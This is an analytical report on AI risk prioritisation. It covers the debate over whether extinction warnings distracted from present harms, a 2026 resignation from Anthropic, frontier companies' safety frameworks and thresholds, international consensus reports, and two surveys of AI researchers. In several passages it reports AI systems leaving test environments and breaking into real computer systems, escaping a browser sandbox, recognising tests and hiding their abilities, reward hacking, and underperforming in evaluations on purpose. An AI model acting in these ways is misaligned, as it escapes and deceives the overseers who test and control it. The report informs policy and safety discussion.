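Google searches are a rough check on what people do outside experiments. Searches for "AI ethics" were about one standard deviation higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and those warnings. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation, while those for lethal autonomous weapons fell by the same amount. ChatGPT was also raising general interest in AI, so many of these searches might have increased anyway. In a simple statistical model that allows for this interest, greater interest in extinction went with slightly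 fewer searches about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League, but for most topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

The warnings may have attracted too little attention to distract many people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the one-sentence statement and an international summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

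The main American funders of AI ethics kept giving after the warnings. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It also gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have begun before the warnings.

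AI safety has since received far more money, but that doesn't prove anyone diverted it. Coefficient Giving chooses between AI and problems such as pandemics and global health, so if it hadn't funded AI safety, the money might have gone to malaria nets rather than to audits of biased software. A direct trade-off is more likely at a university or government agency with a fixed budget for AI research.

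Donations for AI safety may have affected institutions more than the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over a decade wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that this supplied staff to AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the US government. For example, Loi and colleagues note that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This is evidence of access to power, but it doesn't show that Heinrich neglected present harms as a result.

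Evidence on whether the warnings distracted regulators is mixed. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that stories about AI risk constrain what governments do. But President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued a few months after the 2023 warnings, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights that year.

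The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with topics related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. An international meeting has good reason to discuss dangers that no country can handle alone, but ministers who attend it still have less time for other problems.

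Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He no longer thinks it holds for individual opinions or for the coalitions that lobby governments. He thinks the safety and ethics camps have benefited from each other's campaigns, even though they are generally unwilling to work together and rarely engage with each other's papers. Citation counts also suggest this lack of engagement between their papers. Some safety advocates have the opposite worry, that politicians who dislike campaigns against bias now distrust anything with "safety" in its name.

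### Why the warnings persuaded so few people

Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand action on AI, but think warnings of extinction are a bad way to achieve this. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot, but has no experience of machines taking over the world.

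To test this, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 random sets of four messages. Participants picked the most and least compelling message in each set, which gives a clearer ranking than asking people to rate messages one at a time.

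Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. This kind of test compares messages with each other, so a message that comes last can still persuade some people.

A longer conversation may work better. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if developers faced no restrictions, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, and half already put the risk at 50% or more.

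Polls conflict on the longer trend. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people have remained concerned about loss of control. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a survey by the Seismic Foundation in which the figure fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Two of the four researchers behind the message test work for that foundation, a group of marketing specialists focused on AI safety. The difference therefore probably reflects question wording more than disagreement about the danger.

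Trippenbach and colleagues hope that people who are worried about jobs and children will support rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. This reverses the distraction argument, since concern about present harms would draw attention to extreme ones. But it might not work, because a law against romantic chatbots for children could pass with wide support and do nothing to slow the development of superintelligence.

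### The resignation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, where he had worked for four months after a period at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that some of the people building AI believed it could end human life by 2030.

Recent events made the warning easier to believe. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that summer, about a week apart, that their models had left test environments and entered real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, had asked the US government to support tools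 for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, which amounts to more than 800 million expected deaths, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that without better alignment, people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence and most could then die. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that a year earlier Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

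These views had been expressed before, but now reached a far larger audience. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and a resignation from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Within two days of Coxon's post, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had asked for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

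Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had made people more receptive to the warning about extinction. In a recent poll, 64% of respondents said it wasn't a good thing to build data centres rapidly, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. If Lichtenberg is right, a present harm helped the warning spread. Lichtenberg also points to "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible just because they keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so 100 million views don't make Coxon's warning more credible than Leike's.

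### Was it marketing?

Some people saw the posts as an advertisement for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. They reasoned that a product that might be powerful enough to destroy the world would attract investors.

Coxon replied that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI too. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in overseeing their models, which had become harder to monitor and often detected tests.

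This answer doesn't cover Hubinger, who still worked for Anthropic. But a company trying to advertise itself would be unlikely to announce that it has no plan for controlling its future product. Bostrom and MIRI were also warning about superintelligence long before anyone could make money from it. A financial motive could explain why a company tolerates such statements, but it wouldn't show that its employees don't believe them or affect whether they are true.

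The computer scientist Cal Newport took the posts at face value and was furious. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the danger comes from a narrow class of AI agents, those that developers equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards and leave running for days without supervision. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and then carries it out. Ordinary coding agents seem much safer. OpenAI had checked tens of millions of records of their behaviour and found no high-severity incidents.

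Newport doubts that such agents could become superintelligent on their own, but he thinks they could still do enormous damage. He proposes that companies stop building the dangerous kind, which he believes would cost them almost no revenue. He may be underestimating demand, since a customer who wants an agent to finish several days of programming also wants it to work unsupervised for long periods. He blames the companies' persistence on a belief in technological salvation, much as Gebru and Torres do.

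### Limiting AI or preparing for it

Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Coxon complained that competition makes this difficult for any one company. A legal limit on model capabilities would remove some of that pressure by binding all American companies, though not their Chinese competitors.

Any such limit needs an answer to what makes one model more powerful than another, a question Mitchell raised in 2023. One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely words, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

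But companies could respond to a limit on perplexity with more reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error from rewards. This can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. Reward hacking arises in this kind of training, so the limit could worsen one of the field's oldest problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued for different priorities in their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society but think the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change.

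Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make resilience their main aim, so that society can withstand harm from AI and recover from it. Resilience is useful under very different forecasts of AI. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is better protected against criminals today and against an AI system that escapes its developers' control later. Such preparation would offer little protection against the superintelligence that MIRI describes, which could take over the power supply, the factories and everything else the hospital depends on.

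## Which risks company frameworks and governments put first

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Their companies have since made more specific promises in safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will test their models for and what they will do if they find them. Governments and international panels have drawn up their own lists. Most of these lists include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but few give discrimination a prominent place. The firmest rules concern weapons and cyberattacks, while the duties on loss of control are vaguer.

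### How a safety framework works

A framework names a risk and sets a threshold, a level of ability at which a model could seriously increase that risk. The company tests whether new models have reached the threshold. If one has, the company must add safeguards before releasing it or, in the most dangerous cases, before developing it further.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools of 2021 could. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft, and guard against misuse before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known pathogens, or could carry out the whole process without human help. OpenAI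 must then halt development until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach any Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that involves turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It also broke out of a well-protected web browser and took control of the computer running it.

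In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest training run until 28 August. It trained its Astra model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It then judged the remaining risk low enough to release Astra.

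The case shows that a threshold can delay a valuable product, though the pause was also a response to the Hugging Face break-in. It also shows how much discretion the company has, since OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough. The framework called for a halt, but OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Whether that broke the rule depends partly on whether Astra reached the threshold in early August, when OpenAI first decided that it might have, or in September. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became this capable, but it was still planning the update two weeks before the announcement about Astra.

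Anthropic has loosened the link between thresholds and safeguards. It originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

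### Thresholds at three leading companies

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and OpenAI's rules. OpenAI has two sets of rules, its main framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to comply with European and Californian requirements.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
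|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Under study | Same two thresholds |
| Cyberattack | None | Two thresholds | One threshold |
| AI research by AI | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds |
| Loss of control | One threshold, for sabotage by misaligned AI | Under study; three mostly exploratory tiers in the 2026 document | One lower-level threshold, for stealth and awareness of its situation |
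| Manipulation | None | Dropped in 2025; in the 2026 document, but without tiers | One exploratory threshold |
| Discrimination | None | None | None |

A company may still work on a risk without having a threshold for it. Anthropic has usage rules and a research programme on AI's effects on society, and Google has broader policies on responsible AI. But Anthropic's lack of a cyberattack threshold is striking, because its own models broke into three organisations' systems in July 2026.

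The row on AI research by AI is less familiar than the others. A model that speeds up AI research could lead to much more dangerous models before people have prepared for them, even if it doesn't directly hurt anyone itself. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its main thresholds, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends slightly more than level 2 for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for models that could replace any team of its AI researchers. By this measure, it treats automated AI research as the most dangerous capability on its list. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are also strictest for automated AI research, and include controls to stop even a company's chief executive from using its models to cause a catastrophe.

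This threshold has been hard to define. Under Anthropic's policy, a model reaches it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast, probably because of automation. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. If AI tools doubled the speed of research but a chip shortage halved it again, progress would look normal. Anthropic decided in July that this case wouldn't count, because the trend might simply continue. Someone who worried that the shortage would end might prefer to count it.

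The companies have much less specific plans for loss of control. Google DeepMind's threshold is for a model so good at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company would then assess the risk periodically and, if it found the risk unacceptable, add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Its own plan is mainly to report on its models' behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only one of OpenAI's three main categories that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. A model that reached the High threshold for speeding up AI research would trigger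 only security controls.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The paper described the planned safeguards against loss of control as "vastly underdeveloped", with companies mostly describing open research questions. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, but nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable model reliably aligned, whereas a company can already install a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. The frameworks therefore reflect both the risks that worry companies and the safeguards they know how to build.

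### Risks added and dropped

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework in April 2025. It said the risk didn't meet its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that many of the solutions would have to come from society as a whole. It said it would continue to ban the use of its products for political campaigning and to investigate attempts to manipulate public opinion. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the changes and that some praised the clearer risk categories.

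In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of risks for further research. It said that building a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge and material that is hard to obtain, and that companies can't fully study the danger without access to classified information. It also split up an older category, "model autonomy". Self-improvement got its own thresholds, and the ability to survive and spread without human help went on the research list because OpenAI considered the threat too poorly understood.

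Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind instead added a persuasion risk to its framework. It called this "harmful manipulation", meaning the misuse of a model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour when the stakes are high. The first version of the framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. In February 2025, the company added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals.

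Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind says that manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. But it thinks a slow harm can still deserve a threshold, and it has set one for manipulation that it calls exploratory.

OpenAI put manipulation back in its rules in May 2026 because of the law. The new document covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its threshold for severe harm is roughly California's, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI now has two definitions of severe harm, and one requires far more deaths than the other. It set no tiers for manipulation, and it still thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

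Most recently, in April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower thresholds for harms that are significant but not severe. One of these, for stealth, applies before a model is capable enough to trigger the stricter rules on AI research.

### Companies that chose differently

NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips used for training AI, included large-scale unlawful discrimination in its 2025 risk framework, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. The company also considers what people will use a model for and how independently the model will act, so it can rate the same model as riskier in a hospital than in a video game.

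Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, concentrated on harms its customers might face soon. Its 2025 framework covers malware and child sexual exploitation, as well as harms from ordinary use, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. Cohere argued that research on more distant dangers was still too immature to show how likely they were. It came last in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, with 8%. The score partly reflects how little Cohere had promised, but the assessment was also designed to measure preparation for catastrophes, which weren't the company's main concern.

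The South Korean internet company NAVER came closer to the traditional ranking in AI safety in its 2024 framework, which named loss of control and misuse as the two main risks. The company planned to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold.

These choices may reflect business interests as much as beliefs about the future. A bank that buys a model from Cohere could face a lawsuit over biased lending, so Cohere has a commercial reason to care about bias. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build the most capable models, so they are more likely to create a new danger first.

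### What a threshold does to research

To apply a threshold, a company has to design tests of whether a model has reached it, repeat them as models improve, and find out whether the safeguards work. When OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level, it extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools, and engineers had to move many research projects to more secure systems. A risk without a threshold creates none of these obligations, so people working on it have to compete for staff and computing power in other ways.

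Google DeepMind and OpenAI treat manipulation differently. After Google DeepMind added it to its framework, a representative told Axios that the company had developed a new set of tests for it (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). OpenAI has no threshold for manipulation and says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. It studies how persuasive its models are, but the results can't trigger a delay under its main framework.

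OpenAI's rules for choosing risks reinforce this pattern. It gives a capability thresholds only if the danger meets five conditions:

1. There is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe.
4. The harm would be new, in that people couldn't have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

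Under the second condition, a risk without a good test gets no threshold, and without a threshold there is less reason to develop a test. OpenAI's research categories are meant to solve this problem. The company has promised to develop tests for dangers such as models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and some of these dangers may later get thresholds.

Discrimination fails for other reasons. Employers discriminated long before 2021, so it fails the fourth condition, and a court can order compensation, so it probably fails the fifth. Researchers can measure discrimination, and the total harm could be severe. Suppose employers used a model to screen 50 million job applicants a year, and bias cost one in 20 of them $10,000. The damage would be $25 billion a year, or $200 billion after eight years.

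Passive loss of control, through growing dependence on AI, might be impossible to reverse. It is harder for company frameworks to cover because no single model would cause it and it's unclear what a company would test for. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies also scored near zero on plans to look for risks that nobody has identified yet.

The effect of thresholds is easiest to see inside companies. It extends only partly to published research, where few papers study these severe risks directly.

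### The European and British lists

In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with its AI Act. The code requires companies to assess four specified risks from the most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI later adopted the same four in its Frontier Governance Framework.

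An earlier draft of the code also required companies to assess large-scale illegal discrimination, but the experts who wrote it took this off the compulsory list in March 2025. Companies must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over these because they first have to decide whether such a risk exists and is systemic. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable general-purpose models. This definition resembles OpenAI's condition that a harm be new, and it fits discrimination poorly because much simpler software can also discriminate.

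Britain narrowed its priorities more openly in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had previously included AI's effects on society among its main subjects. The government said it would now concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

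After its name changed, the institute gave bias a lower priority but kept working on both deliberate misuse and loss of control, which is the problem many AI safety researchers put first. In July 2025, it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research with partners from several countries.

Governments have started to rely on the companies' frameworks as well as writing their own lists of risks. GovAI notes that the frameworks served as a foundation for the AI Act and for laws in California and New York. The Californian law requires the largest developers to publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues report that each violation of that framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to violate.

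### What international panels agreed on

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, groups risks without ranking them. The groups are malicious use, including crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons; malfunctions, including unreliable systems and loss of control; and wider effects on jobs and human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues thought that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ways. They also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed.

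The two editions of the Singapore Consensus come closer to a ranking, because they aim to identify research priorities. Scientists, companies and government institutes drew up the first after a meeting in April 2025. They divided research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The second edition followed a meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It added a fourth area, resilience, because growing numbers of accidents and misuse cases had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

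The 2025 edition included research on loss of control, but mostly as preparation for more capable systems. By 2026, the contributors considered models that undermine oversight a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. They called three research priorities critical because of the past year's events: evaluating and controlling such models, preventing and withstanding misuse, and improving the safety of models that anyone can download.

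The contributors gave two main reasons for the change. Some models can detect when people are testing them, and may then hide dangerous abilities or behave better than they otherwise would. Companies also increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, including in safety tests, so people may struggle to check whether the supervision works. The scientists met before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had left their test environments, so those incidents probably had little influence on the change.

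Evidence that models can recognise tests strengthens the case for more research on loss of control, because a company testing such a model may wrongly conclude that it hasn't reached any of the company's thresholds, including those for weapons and cyberattacks. The evidence doesn't show that extinction has become likely, since a model that recognises a test is still under human control.

The 2026 edition also includes some present harms that company frameworks mostly leave out, such as sexual images of children and chatbots that reinforce vulnerable users' harmful beliefs. For the images, the contributors thought the science was fairly mature and the main obstacle was getting companies to adopt common standards. A problem can therefore be urgent for governments even when more research would help more elsewhere.

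The international lists are not fully independent of each other. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and, with Russell, Song and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, helped lead the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which makes the lists' agreement on loss of control less surprising. But the contributors also included people from Alibaba, Huawei, Microsoft, the United Nations Development Programme and several governments, so the priorities had some support well beyond the usual AI safety community.

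It's easier to agree on what to study than on what to forbid. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign, although scientists from both countries had helped write the Singapore Consensus.

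### Should only severe harms have thresholds?

Companies that set thresholds only for severe harms say they don't want less serious problems to draw attention away from the worst ones. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and deals with other concerns elsewhere.

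Another argument for putting catastrophic risks first is that the law already provides remedies for some other harms. In many countries, someone who loses a job or a loan because of biased software can sue the employer or bank for compensation, and the company can correct the software. Compensation and corrections would help little after an engineered pandemic, so the precautions have to come before the model's release. Capability thresholds also suit dangers that appear once a model becomes capable enough, such as helping to design a pathogen. Even a weak model can discriminate, so there is no particular level of ability at which a company should start to worry about bias.

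The last point is a reason to test for bias differently rather than less. A company could, for example, refuse to release any model that treated otherwise identical applicants differently by more than a set amount. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that bias won't disappear just because models become more capable.

Critics also doubt that existing law fills the gap. An applicant may never learn that software rejected them, let alone prove why. In the United States, a practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms one group without good reason, even if nobody intended the harm. This rule matters for AI because programmers rarely set out to discriminate. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. People can still sue, but they have to find the evidence and pay the lawyers themselves.

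The gap may be larger for manipulation. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, it cited its support for state legislation on the origin of AI-generated content. Those laws can help people recognise a fake photograph, but they do little about a chatbot that changes a user's mind over months of conversation.

Legal protection against severe harms is also weak. Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what would count as a violation under the Californian law, and a $1 million fine is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. Companies therefore have considerable freedom in how they handle both kinds of harm. But for risks from weapons or AI research, they have at least published a standard that employees, journalists and courts can hold them to.

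## What experts rank first, and how the question changes the answer

Company frameworks and international reports show what small groups of staff, officials and invited scientists could agree on. Surveys can reach thousands of AI researchers outside those groups, but two of the largest have results that seem to conflict. In one, the typical researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. In the other, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

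### Two large surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the first survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents had to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then assign probabilities totalling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Each respondent also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

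| Outcome in the question | Respondents | Median answer | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

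In the third question, the median probability of extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. Losing control is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

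The result also depends on which average is used. The second question had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because some people gave very high answers. A journalist could truthfully report either as the average researcher's view.

A team at University College London (UCL) ran the other survey in June and July 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses responses from 4,260 researchers. One question asked them to describe in their own words the single thing that most worried them about AI. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, placing some answers in two or three.

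Malicious use came first, with 10.6% of answers, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Bias got 4.5%, alignment and control 4.0%, and existential risk 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks does not match what most AI researchers worry about.

No category was large, so the order depends partly on where the team drew the boundaries. The team could have grouped some answers about "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) with existential risk and alignment. That group would have had up to 12% of the answers, more than any category in the published list. But merging the categories about how people use AI would produce a group of nearly 25%. The list also mixes causes with outcomes, so a researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to kill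 everyone might appear under malicious use rather than existential risk.

### How both results can be true

Suppose 100 researchers answer both surveys as follows.

| Number of researchers | Chance they give to extinction | Greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1% | Misinformation |
| 10 | 5% | Lost jobs |
| 42 | 10% | Malicious use |
| 3 | 50% | Extinction |

In this invented example, the group's median estimate of the chance of extinction is 5%, and 45% of the group put it at 10% or more, but only 3% name extinction as their greatest worry. These figures closely match the real results of both surveys.

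The 42 researchers in the third row are not necessarily inconsistent when they give extinction a substantial chance but name something else. They may worry most about what is already happening or what they think they can influence. Someone can also think extinction deserves the most money without feeling more anxious about it than about their own job.

The 2023 survey contains both patterns. In it, 1,345 of the respondents rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% calling for "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh. Grace and colleagues note that people might have found a development concerning because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

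70% of respondents wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. The question defined such research as any aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI, so someone worried only about bias could agree. Respondents also read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

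### The dispute over methods

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the framing of the 2023 survey undermines its findings. They say it treats AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain the researchers' views are. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. An open question at least avoids suggesting extinction to respondents who had never thought about it.

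Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and half of respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction. Respondents were also eligible for payment, which gave people with no special interest in the subject a reason to take part. Grace criticises the UCL team for not reporting any efforts to reduce or measure bias from people who didn't reply, and for a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for the 2023 survey.

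The UCL paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started and 5,318 (5.3%) finished. After removing people who hadn't confirmed their consent, the team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%). The 2023 survey's 15% response rate also includes people who answered only some of the questions, but 14% of those invited reached the end. By any comparable measure, the 2023 survey's response rate was two to three times as high as UCL's.

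A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. If researchers whose greatest worry is extinction were twice as likely as others to answer the UCL survey, their true share would be about 1.7% rather than the reported 3.4%. If they were half as likely to answer, it would be about 6.6%. In both cases, only a small minority of researchers would worry most about extinction.

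The AI Impacts data provide a good test of whether worried people inflated its figures. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited. The two surveys' results therefore probably differ much more because of their questions than because of who replied.

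Sampling probably had a larger effect in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which asked a self-selected Harvard audience a slightly altered version of the extinction question. Even before the talk, the audience's median answer was about ten times that of AI researchers. Selection could also make researchers look too hopeful, because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns, expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field's potential.

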